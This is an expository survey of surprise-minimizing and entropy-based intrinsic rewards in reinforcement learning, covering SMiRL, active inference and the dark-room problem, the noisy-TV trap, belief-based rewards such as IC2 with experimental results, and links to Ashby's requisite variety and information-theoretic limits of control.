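More recent robotics research has mostly developed other related methods. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025), whose intended uses include legged robots, minimizes the entropy of the robot's sequence of actions, given the sequence of states. This makes the robot's own behavior simple and consistent, but does not directly reward it for making its surroundings more stable.

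Two projects on teams of robots use active inference, in which agents choose actions using a model of how their observations arise. In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), each robot keeps a belief about which goals the team might be pursuing and infers its teammates' intentions from what it observes. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (2026) aims to keep robots from gathering the same information twice. If two robots each expect to gain one bit by inspecting the same room, and the second inspection would add nothing, adding their expected gains gives two bits, but the team gains only one. The robots therefore commit to plans in turn, and each counts only the information its plan would add to the plans before it. These robots seek observations they cannot yet predict in order to reduce their uncertainty,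 whereas SMiRL would penalize such observations for being unfamiliar.

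## Why not hide in a dark room?

SMiRL and active inference both draw on the free-energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain how living things stay alive. Its central claim is that organisms persist by keeping their sensations within an expected range. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026) illustrates this with examples from a textbook on the theory. A fish has to stay in water, and a person has to keep their temperature and heart rate within narrow limits. "Expected" means that the organism's model gives the sensation a high probability, so leaving the range is surprising in the technical sense. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) therefore states the principle as a requirement to minimize long-term average surprise.

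To calculate the surprise of an observation o exactly, an organism would have to consider every hidden state that could have caused it. The theory therefore uses a substitute, the variational free energy:

F = −log p(o) + KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)).

Here q(s) is the organism's belief about the hidden state, and p(s|o) is the belief it should hold after observing o. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Free energy can also be rearranged to avoid the long sum. Perception lowers free energy by improving the belief, as when someone looks again and sees that what they took for an apple is a frog. Action lowers it by changing the observation, as when someone who is too warm opens a window. Active inference explains behaviour by treating both perception and action as ways to lower free energy.

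### The objection and the first reply

A dark, silent, empty room offers almost no surprises, so if animals minimize surprise, it's puzzling that they don't find such a room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

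Friston replies that the objection confuses the entropy of sensations with average surprise. The entropy of sensations is low in a dark room, but average surprise also depends on the creature's model, and evolution and experience have given most animals a model in which long periods of darkness are improbable. An animal that expects a rich, stimulating environment will therefore find the room surprising and leave. Some cave animals have different models and do live in the dark. Schwartenbeck and colleagues add innate expectations that rule out low blood sugar and dehydration, and a later paper by Friston and a co-author adds an expectation of company.

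Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1/16 and divides the rest equally among four daylight scenes. Every moment in the dark room carries 4 bits of surprise, although the entropy there is zero. Outdoors, where the four scenes occur equally often, the entropy is 2 bits and the average surprise is 2.09 bits. A creature that minimizes surprise would therefore go outdoors, provided its model stays fixed. If the model adapted to the room, surprise there would fall towards zero.

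The reply explains behaviour mostly by the agent's model, and Thornton objected to this in the original conversation. He imagined camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise but use different models. When a patch of pink appears, a robot that models only the statistics of images finds it unsurprising, since coloured blobs are normal, and does nothing. Another, which models football and the wider world, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. If any model is allowed, surprise minimization is compatible with almost any behaviour. Friston answered that natural selection restricts the choice of model. Clark agreed in part, but doubted that the principle alone could explain why a species has its particular expectations.

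### Does the reply explain too much?

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) develops this worry into a dilemma, after rejecting two easier answers. Hunger would not drive a pure minimizer of prediction error out of the room, because hunger there gets predictably worse until the creature dies. Exploring might improve later predictions, but people also dance, ride rollercoasters and give to charity, and it's hard to see all of this as practice at prediction.

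The remaining answer is that people predict they will not linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare this answer with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" explains nothing if it can account for any behaviour. Similarly, either people do not make all the predictions the theory needs, or the theory is trivially true because one can always supply a prediction to match what someone did.

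They also ask why a failed prediction should lead to action. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it may be easier. Some predictions might be impossible to revise, but people on hunger strike or a religious fast seem to revise their predictions about eating or drinking.

In *Controlled Optimism*, one of two published replies, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that creatures hold optimistic predictions with varying confidence, or "precision". During a famine, the body still expects adequate glucose, which keeps the animal foraging. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation temporarily has higher precision than the bodily one. They say the theory makes definite predictions about what an organism will do once researchers specify the organism, its niche and its initial expectations.

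Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimizes prediction error over the long run has to learn about its world, so it will leave the dark room even if this raises error for a while. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, and accept that these models may not explain rollercoasters or poetry in detail.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, responded by adding a drip and a thermostat to the room. This "Homeostatic Room" meets every bodily expectation, yet most people would still want to leave. If optimistic predictions also cover seeing friends and going on hikes, then "optimistic" seems to mean "desired", and the theory has reintroduced the desires it was meant to replace. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because someone who predicts drinking too much tonight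 may bring less cash to prevent it, whereas the theory suggests that they should act to make the prediction come true. Seth and colleagues appeal to the long run to explain curiosity but do not say how long that is, and a terminally ill person may still take an exciting trip that can hardly improve their future predictions. Klein (2020), in the archived letter *Predictive Processing*, adds that a long-run answer comes too late when a lion is approaching.

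The critics have the stronger case on human motivation. The test that Van de Cruys and colleagues propose is informative only if researchers can establish the expectations without inferring them from the behaviour they want to explain. Predictable behaviour is in any case weak evidence that an agent is minimizing prediction error. As the forum post *It's Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error* points out, almost any agent that knows its environment well will repeat what works, whatever its goals.

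The charge of triviality matters less for an artificial agent, because a designer can write down its expectations in advance. These expectations then work much like a reward. Schwartenbeck and colleagues define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its prior probability, so an outcome the agent "expects" is one it values.

### Preferences and information gain

When an active-inference agent plans, it scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, and favours policies with low scores. Furutanpey and Dustdar write it with three terms:

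G(π) = −E[log p(o|C)] − E[KL(q(s|o,π)‖q(s|π))] − E[KL(q(θ|o,s,π)‖q(θ))].

The first term, the preference term, is high when the policy leads to observations that are improbable under p(o|C), where C stands for the agent's preferences. The second measures expected information gain about the hidden state s, which is how much an observation is expected to change the agent's belief about s. The third does the same for θ, the unknown rules of the environment. Both information gains are subtracted, so learning more lowers the score.

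In a simulation from *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026), an agent had to learn how a gate worked and could also visit a cue that revealed that trial's reward condition. The agent began by testing the gate and shifted to the cue as it learned the gate's rules. A version that knew the rules from the start went straight to the cue.

Suppose a creature in a dark room somewhat prefers darkness. It gives a dark observation a probability of 0.4 and each of four lit scenes 0.15. The room has four equally likely layouts, and switching on a lamp will show which is correct. The creature already knows how the lamp works, so it only has the layout left to learn.

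| Choice | Preference term (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Switch on the lamp for the first time | 2.74 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Keep the lamp on once the layout is known | 2.74 | 0 | 2.74 |

Information gain gives the creature a reason to switch on the lamp and learn the room's layout, but in an unchanging room that reason soon runs out, and the creature switches the lamp off again. A lasting reason to stay in the light has to come from the preference term. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that expected free energy solves the dark-room problem, but its explanation is that humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, and that expectation is a preference in this sense.

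If the agent has no preferences, p(o|C) is the same for every observation and the preference term cannot affect its choices. Only information gain remains, as Kiefer and *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) both note. The agent will still try the lamp once, but afterwards has no reason to choose light over darkness or being fed over starving.

Removing preferences can even produce the opposite drive. Schwartenbeck and colleagues score a policy by how closely the distribution of its outcomes, d, matches a desired distribution, p:

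−KL(d‖p) = H(d) + Σ d(s) log p(s).

If all outcomes are equally desirable, the last term is constant and the best policy is the one with the highest entropy. Under a theory that starts from minimizing surprise, it is then best to visit every state equally often.

Minimizing free energy also does not automatically produce curiosity. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) show that what they consider the most natural extension of free energy into the future discourages exploration. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for moving a belief far from its starting point. Applied to future observations, that penalty makes an agent avoid evidence that would change its mind. Expected free energy is this extension minus the expected information gain, so the subtraction needs its own justification. The paper offers one by starting from a different objective, the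 divergence between predicted and desired futures.

### Why SMiRL needs an unstable world

SMiRL has no fixed preference term or reward for information, and its model starts afresh in each episode. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that Friston's answer relies on expectations that evolution has built into an organism, and SMiRL's reward has no equivalent. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may find a trivial way to keep entropy low in a static environment, so they chose unstable environments for their experiments.

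Seeding the history gives SMiRL something like an expectation, but the agent's own experience gradually outweighs the seed. Berseth and colleagues seeded the history of the humanoid that learned to walk with eight recorded walks of 256 steps each, and it learned faster and fell less often.

The designer's choice of what the agent senses also matters. SMiRL measures how unfamiliar a state is and ignores the order of states, so Sun and Firestone's point about hunger does not carry over directly. A steadily rising hunger signal is easy to predict, but each new level is unfamiliar to the agent. If hunger were part of the state, a SMiRL agent would have some reason to eat. Otherwise, starvation would not lower the agent's reward until it affected something else the agent could sense.

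Even an unstable environment can contain a dark room. The safe room in HauntedHouse is one, and reaching it counted as a success in the experiment because enemies were waiting outside. SMiRL alone explored too little to reach it, and the agent found better ways to reduce surprise only when it also received a bonus for visiting rare states. For an agent with a limited view, hiding from moving objects may be simpler than stopping them.

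### The noisy television

A novelty-seeking agent can get stuck in the opposite way, watching a television that shows random static. Every picture is new and the next one never becomes predictable, so an agent rewarded for unfamiliar images or prediction errors may watch forever without learning anything.

Viteri and colleagues prove a version of this result for a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At startup, the agent chooses between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play mode leaves that question unanswered but keeps the display showing random colours, whose odds the agent already knows. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode. After that, each display step carries 1 bit in play mode and none in inspection mode. An agent that maximizes total discounted surprise therefore always chooses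 to play, however patient it is. This is the optimal policy for the reward, so better training would not solve the problem.

Information gain about the rules avoids this trap because it excludes randomness that the agent cannot learn to predict. Furutanpey and Dustdar write it as

information gain = expected surprise − average surprise if the rules were known.

If an agent knows that a coin is fair, it expects 1 bit of surprise per toss. Knowing the rules doesn't reduce that surprise, so the information gain about the rules is zero. If the coin has either two heads or two tails and the agent doesn't know which, it gains 1 bit from the first toss and nothing from later ones. Information gain about the state is less effective at keeping the agent from seeking out noise. When the agent can observe the whole state, this term equals the entropy of the predicted next state, which includes the static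 on the screen. An active-inference agent without preferences could therefore still be drawn to the television, and Furutanpey and Dustdar drop the state term from their own method.

Two small grid worlds from Hugessen and colleagues show how minimizing surprise and seeking prediction errors can each fail. In Maze, nothing changes unless the agent moves, so a surprise minimizer can stand still and ignore the exit. In Butterflies, the agent's task is to catch insects that move at random. Minimizing surprise suits this task, but an agent that seeks prediction errors may follow the insects because their movements are unpredictable.

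The dark-room failure thus arises in worlds with a quiet place that is easy to reach and stay in, and the noisy-TV failure arises in worlds with a lasting source of randomness that the agent can observe but not learn to predict. A house with an empty cupboard and an untuned television has both features. The relative entropy gap summarizes a whole environment in a single number, so someone could use it to rate such a house as stable or unstable without detecting either trap.

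## What changes when the agent sees only part of the world?

An agent with a limited view can make its observations predictable without making anything outside its view more predictable. Suppose a robot's camera shows a whole field, where a goat wanders at random among four spots. The goat's position adds 2 bits of surprise to every image. If the robot turns its camera to a blank wall, the images soon carry no surprise, even though the goat still wanders as before.

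### Why looking away lowers surprise

Take the goat's position as the state, and suppose that the camera adds no noise. Then

H(state) = H(observation) + H(state | observation).

The last term is the average uncertainty about the state after the robot sees the image. When the camera faces the field, the observation has 2 bits of entropy and no uncertainty about the state remains. When it faces the wall, the observation has no entropy and all 2 bits of uncertainty remain. Turning the camera only moves entropy from one term to the other, whereas penning the goat in one spot would remove the entropy.

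SMiRL's reward assumes that the agent can see the state. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, point out that if the model is fitted to observations instead, the agent can ignore any variation it can keep out of view. They also find a gap in an argument from the free-energy literature that low sensory entropy implies low entropy in the environment's hidden states. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and observations. A camera facing a wall breaks that assumption, because its picture stays the same however things are arranged outside its view.

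### From images to beliefs

Rhinehart and colleagues' remedy is to measure surprise over the agent's beliefs instead of its images. In their example, which is hypothetical like SMiRL's house, a goat walks out of view while the agent is chopping down a tree, and the agent's belief about the goat's position spreads out. To keep its beliefs concentrated in the long run, the agent would have to find the goat and fence it in.

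The beliefs come from a latent state-space model, a neural network that learns its own compact description of the environment from images and actions. This description is the latent state, z. At each step:

1. The model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action.
2. It combines the prediction with the new image, which gives the current belief q_t(z).
3. It reconstructs the image from the latent state.

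Training improves the reconstructions and shrinks the gap between the prediction and the belief, so the latent state comes to hold whatever helps predict the next image. The prediction step keeps working when an object leaves the image. If a ball was rolling left when the camera turned away, the model can still estimate its position two steps later, and the belief spreads out as the prediction becomes less reliable.

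In the experiments, z consisted of 16 variables with 16 possible values each. If the variables are independent, 256 probabilities describe a distribution over about 18 quintillion combinations. The program built each belief from a weighted mixture of five such distributions.

It also kept a running average of all the beliefs in the episode so far:

q̄_t(z) = average of q_k(z) over the steps k up to t.

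This average of the beliefs plays the same role as SMiRL's model p and is likewise reset each episode. The entropy of a single belief q_t is the belief entropy, and the entropy of the average is an estimate of the latent visitation entropy. If the agent is always sure of the state but the state keeps changing, the belief entropy can be low at every step while the entropy of the average is high.

SMiRL's policy takes as input the model that sets its reward. The policy of Rhinehart and colleagues receives the probabilities that describe the current belief, but not the running average on which its reward depends. It can therefore receive the same input at two moments and earn different rewards.

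### Making the model notice moving things

A moving object can affect these rewards only if the model represents it. An agent that has never seen a goat, for example, has no uncertainty about where the goat is and could earn high rewards by standing still. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a separate exploration policy solely to collect experience on which the model performs badly.

An ensemble of seven models predicts how the latent state changes. The exploration policy receives a high reward when the seven models assign very different log-probabilities to what happened. Early in training, one model might give a particle a 90% chance of moving left and another only 10%. Once all seven have learned that the chance is 50%, their predictions match and the reward disappears, even though the particle's movement is still just as unpredictable. In principle, this avoids the noisy-TV problem.

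In each round of training, the exploration policy and the control policy each collect 20 episodes. The latent state-space model learns from both sets, but the control policy learns only from its own. Exploration therefore helps the control policy only by improving the beliefs from which the program computes that policy's reward.

### Four rewards

Rhinehart and colleagues compare four rewards for the control policy. They call both their main method and its reward IC2, short for Intrinsic Control via Information Capture.

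| Reward | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Σ q_t log q_t | The agent is sure of the current latent state |
| State information gain | KL(q_t‖prediction) | The new image changes the belief a lot |
| Niche creation | Σ q_t log q̄_t | The agent is sure of a latent state that is familiar from this episode |
| IC2 | Σ q_t log (q̄_t/q_t) | The belief resembles the average of past beliefs |

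The certainty reward is the negative entropy of the agent's belief q_t, and the IC2 reward is −KL(q_t‖q̄_t). The niche creation reward is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs. If the agent is certain that the latent state is s, the IC2 reward reduces to log q̄_t(s).

Three of these rewards are closely related. Since

log q̄_t = log q_t + log (q̄_t/q_t),

averaging both sides under q_t gives

niche creation = certainty + IC2.

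The entropy of the average belief splits in the same way. Let q̄ be the average over a whole episode of T steps. Because q̄ is the average of the q_t,

H(q̄) = −Σ_z q̄ log q̄ = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_z q_t log q̄,

and splitting the logarithm as before gives

H(q̄) = average of H(q_t) + average of KL(q_t‖q̄).

The average of H(q_t) is the agent's average uncertainty. The average of KL(q_t‖q̄) measures drift, which is how far the agent's beliefs move from their average, q̄, during the episode. The certainty reward penalizes uncertainty, IC2 penalizes drift, and niche creation penalizes both. During an episode, the program can average only the beliefs so far, so the rewards match this split approximately.

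Rhinehart and colleagues state their goal as low latent visitation entropy, which means little uncertainty and little drift. Niche creation rewards this directly. IC2 adds a bonus, H(q_t), for being uncertain, which they include to encourage exploration and perhaps help the agent find a broader niche.

State information gain measures the effect of the new image alone. On average,

entropy of the belief after looking = entropy of the prediction − information gain.

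When an agent makes a single observation and its prediction is fixed, the observation that gains the most information also leaves it the most certain. Over an episode the two goals can differ, because the agent can gain more information by first making the future harder to predict. Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets off chaotic events and only partly understands the results. It gains more information than it would have by standing still, but ends up less certain than before.

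### One object, two positions

Suppose the only thing that varies is whether an object is on the left or the right. If the object is free, each position is equally likely at every step. The table gives uncertainty, drift and the four rewards in bits per step, once the situation has lasted long enough for the average to settle.

| | Free, always in view | Free, never located | Stopped and located |
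|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drift | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| State information gain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| IC2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent watches the object, its belief is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), but the average is (½, ½), so each belief is 1 bit from the average. When the agent never locates the object, its belief and the average both stay at (½, ½).

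The certainty reward gives the agent no reason to stop an object it can already see, and state information gain gives it a reason to leave the object moving. If the object switched sides at every step, the agent could predict each move, so the information gain would fall to zero. The other values in that column would stay the same.

Niche creation is highest only when the agent has both located and stopped the object. Watching the object without stopping it does not increase niche creation. If the agent looks at the free object on every other step, it has half a bit of uncertainty and half a bit of drift, so the total is still 1 bit.

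IC2 gives the agent a reason to stop an object that keeps changing its beliefs, but never finding the object is as good as controlling it. An agent that starts out not knowing where the object is even has a reason not to look, because finding the object moves its belief away from the average. Suppose it takes ten steps of a 100-step episode to find the object, then stops it at once. Its total IC2 reward is about −19 bits, compared with zero if it had never found the object. Under niche creation, the totals are about −29 for finding and stopping the object and −100 for never finding it.

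### Which agents took control?

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments, one of them in two sizes. In each, an agent that sees only part of the scene can stop, trap or shoot something that moves.

TwoRoom has an empty "dark" room and a room where particles bounce around. The agent can tag a nearby particle to stop it permanently. The small version has 5 by 5 cells, two particles and a 3-by-3 view, and the large version has 15 by 15 cells, five particles and a 5-by-5 view. Episodes last 100 steps. In OneRoomCapture3D, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent has 150 steps in which it can freeze the box or pin it against a wall. In DefendTheCenter, a 500-step Doom scenario, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena and can only turn and shoot as monsters approach.

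The comparison also included the sum of niche creation and information gain, SMiRL applied to images, an empowerment method, a random policy and an "oracle" with privileged information. The oracle was a hand-written program in the two room environments and a network trained on the game's own reward in Doom. The experimenters evaluated each method after five million environment steps, running 50 episodes for each of three random seeds.

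| Agent | Particles stopped, small TwoRoom | Particles stopped, large TwoRoom | Box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| State information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on images | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
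| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

IC2 was the only reward that clearly beat random behaviour in every environment. In DefendTheCenter, the IC2 agent kept turning in one direction and shot monsters as they came into view, killing about as many as the oracle.

In DefendTheCenter, the information-gain agent mostly watched the monsters. It turned until one was close, then swung the camera back and forth to keep it in the middle of the picture. A nearby monster fills much of the image and moves unpredictably, so it is a steady source of information as long as it stays alive. Adding niche creation to the reward did not change this. The agent trained on the combined reward did very well in the two room environments but killed no monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues' general conclusion about its control over each environment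 therefore does not hold for Doom.

The same preference for movement appeared in how agents caught the box. The IC2 agent usually went up to it and froze it. The agent with the combined reward tended to pin it against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounced between the wall and the agent. This counted as a capture and left the agent some movement to observe.

Trapping the box, like building the shelter in the SMiRL example, increases the total reward only if the episode is long enough. In the episodes that Rhinehart and colleagues plot, the IC2 and niche creation rewards fell while the agent moved in and rose once it had trapped the box.

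Rhinehart and colleagues report that SMiRL tended to hide. In the small TwoRoom, it stopped less than half as many particles as the random policy but had particles in view about as often (27% of the time against 28%), so visibility gives only weak evidence that it hid there. Other agents more clearly kept away from the particles. The certainty agent had particles in view only 1% of the time in the small version, and both it and the niche creation agent saw almost none in the large one.

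The empowerment method, developed by Zhao and colleagues, estimates from a single image how much the agent's actions could affect what it will observe. An agent rewarded with this estimate showed no controlling behaviour in the room environments. It saw the moving objects somewhat more often than a random agent did in the small TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, but it stopped no particles. Walking or turning already gives an agent a lot of influence over its next image, and once a particle is permanently stopped, the agent has no further choices about how it moves. In Doom, the agent killed slightly more monsters than the random policy. These results come from one way of estimating empowerment from images, so they are limited evidence about empowerment itself.

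### Why did IC2 do better than niche creation?

In theory, niche creation better matches the goal of finding and stopping things, but it did worse than random behaviour on every measure in the table. IC2 did best overall, even though it should tolerate constant uncertainty. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute its advantage in Doom to the uncertainty bonus, which encourages the agent to seek out more monsters before dealing with them.

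The learned model may also be part of the explanation. The two-position example assumes that the agent's uncertainty about an unseen object is accurate. If the model is overconfident about what is out of view, an agent that hides loses little reward under the certainty and niche creation objectives. This would fit the behavior of the certainty agent, which avoided the particles when it should have gone to look at them. The model's uncertain beliefs can also be unstable. Five samples give only a rough picture of where an unseen particle might be, and if that picture shifts from step to step, IC2 treats the shifts as drift. Not looking would then be less rewarding than it is in the example. The experiments did not test these explanations separately, although Rhinehart and colleagues say that IC2 is limited by how well its model represents beliefs.

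The results are strong evidence that an agent can learn to take control without a task reward, and weaker evidence that low latent visitation entropy was the reason. They come from only three seeds, and the environments made control easy because the agent could permanently stop an object with one action. Rhinehart and colleagues also warn that such an agent might learn to trap or disable other robots or living things.

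### The same problem for entropy maximizers

An agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations can see varied things without visiting varied states. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that should search every part of an area for an injured person. If it maximizes the variety of its camera images, it may stay in one spot and point the camera in every direction. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and Restelli, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on how well observation entropy approximates state entropy. These bounds depend only on properties of the observation function.

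*How to Explore with Belief* replaces the images with states sampled from the agent's beliefs. This creates a new loophole, because an agent can raise the entropy of those samples by staying uncertain about where it is. If a robot doesn't know which of four rooms it is in, the samples will cover all four even if it never moves. Zamboni and colleagues call this hallucination and discourage it by penalizing belief entropy. In small grid worlds, the version with the penalty either learned faster or ended with higher true state entropy than the one without it, and was more robust to errors in the beliefs.

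The split into uncertainty and drift shows why the penalty works. Over a long run, the entropy of the sampled states is close to H(q̄), so a maximizer can raise it by increasing either part. If the penalty cancels the uncertainty term completely, only drift remains, and the agent has to raise it by moving to different places that it can recognize. The resulting objective is roughly the IC2 reward with the opposite sign. A minimizer that ignores uncertainty, however, can score well while remaining unsure what state it is in.

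### Belief rewards since 2025

The usual mathematical model of an agent with a limited view is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its rewards depend on the state and the action, so the expected reward is an average over possible states, weighted by the agent's belief (the probability it assigns to each state). Such a reward cannot favour certainty itself. If being sure of "left" and being sure of "right" both earn zero, an even split between them must also earn zero. A ρ-POMDP removes this restriction by letting the reward be any function of the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) notes that such a reward can favour either less uncertainty or more.

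Recent work in this framework mostly rewards the agent for knowing the state, as the certainty reward does, rather than for keeping the state from changing. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) trains an agent to do a task while reducing the entropy of a hidden final outcome, given its observations. If a policy succeeds half the time, the agent should also gather enough evidence to tell which runs succeeded. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) introduces a planner that can use such rewards while the agent is acting and keeps refining its beliefs as it gets more computing time. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) writes the information-gain part of expected free energy as a belief reward and derives a weight of one for it instead of tuning the weight for each environment.

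Two methods apply similar ideas to language models that act over many steps. Rewarding certainty is risky for these models because they can be confident and wrong. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) asks the model a fixed question about its progress and what it still needs to know, and uses the entropy of its answers as a sign of how clear its memory is. It combines this signal with a reward for verified success at the task. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) instead rewards each rise in the log-probability that the model assigns to the true answer. In a game of Twenty Questions, raising the true answer's probability from 1/64 to 1/4 earns 4 bits, and raising it from 1/4 to 1/2 earns 1 more. Growing confidence in a wrong answer earns nothing by itself, but the trainer has to know the true answer.

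Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, show how seeking reliable observations can narrow an agent's range. Their agent lives on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, eight moves apart. It can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. Food comes and goes, so the agent's knowledge soon becomes unreliable. In the experiment, a source that was full five steps ago has a 54% chance of being full now.

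The active-inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. When its choices were nearly deterministic, it settled at one source, where it could both eat and get clear observations. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made its choices less random, it survived longer, but the entropy of its position fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. They compared it with an agent that maximizes the variety of its future actions, which has to stay alive to keep acting. At a setting where the two survived about equally long, the variety-seeking agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it planned only five steps ahead, too few to reach the other corner.

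## Is control a form of entropy reduction?

Researchers linked control to reduced variety long before anyone trained a surprise minimizer. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of regulation in animals and machines), published the law of requisite variety. It concerns a regulator that faces disturbances and has to keep some essential variable, such as body temperature, within bounds. Suppose that whenever the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. To hold the outcome at a single value, it then needs as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* puts this as

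V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K.

Variety, V, can be measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, and K is the variety that passive buffering removes. For example, if a greenhouse is exposed to 16 kinds of weather (4 bits) and its vents have four settings (2 bits), the conditions inside will take at least four different values. If thick glass reduces the 16 kinds of weather to eight distinct disturbances, K is 1 bit and the minimum falls to two values.

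Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) connects the law to one of Claude Shannon's theorems, which limits how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. The connection shows that a regulator needs information as well as enough responses, because the available information limits how well it can select a response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* also includes this second requirement. A greenhouse with 16 vent settings and a broken thermometer has enough responses but no way to choose among them.

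The best-known slogan for Ashby's law of requisite variety is that only variety can destroy variety. Principia Cybernetica Web objects that buffering also destroys it, and gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet usually finds food and escapes poisons. The bacterium also acts many times, and ten successive choices between two actions make 1,024 possible sequences, so even a small repertoire can provide a lot of variety over time.

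### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that watches the molecules of a gas in a container with two compartments. The demon opens a door between the compartments only when this helps to sort the molecules. The gas becomes more orderly with almost no work, which seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. Someone slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half contains the molecule. The molecule can then push the partition into the empty half, like a piston, and do up to k_B·T·ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, one bit of information therefore allows up to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. The second law still holds because using the device repeatedly requires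 erasing its old records, which produces at least as much entropy elsewhere as the device removes.

Whether entropy has fallen therefore depends on what the description includes. If the state leaves out the outdoor air, a SMiRL agent that keeps a room orderly by pumping heat outdoors isn't penalized for that heat. Maxwell's demon also helped inspire IC2, because Rhinehart and colleagues expected an agent that orders its surroundings to gain something like the capacity to do work that a sorted gas has.

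### How much entropy can a controller remove?

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that applies to controllers in general. Let X be the state before the controller acts, C its choice of action, and X′ the state afterwards. A blind controller chooses C without any information about X, while a controller with a sensor can let C depend on X. The theorem is

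H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C).

Here B is the largest fall in entropy that any action chosen without observing the state can produce, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has gathered about the state.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof:

1. Once the controller has settled on an action c, it does exactly what a blind controller would do, but to the narrower range of states that led it to choose c. The action can therefore remove at most B bits from the uncertainty that remained.
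2. Averaging over actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B.
3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Combining these, H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B, and H(X) − H(X|C) is the information I(X; C).

Their simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the agent can flip or leave alone. Flipping it without a sensor only swaps the two values, so the bit stays just as uncertain and B is zero. With a perfect sensor, the agent can flip the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, so the bit always ends up as 0 and the agent has removed 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends up as 1 in 10% of cases. That leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the agent has removed 0.53 bits, exactly the information the sensor supplied.

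A controller can also gather information that it cannot use to reduce entropy. Suppose the bit starts as 1 in 90% of cases, so its entropy is already 0.47 bits. The same sensor now supplies 0.21 bits of information. When the sensor reads 1, the bit is very probably 1, as the agent would have guessed anyway. When it reads 0, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping it makes no difference.

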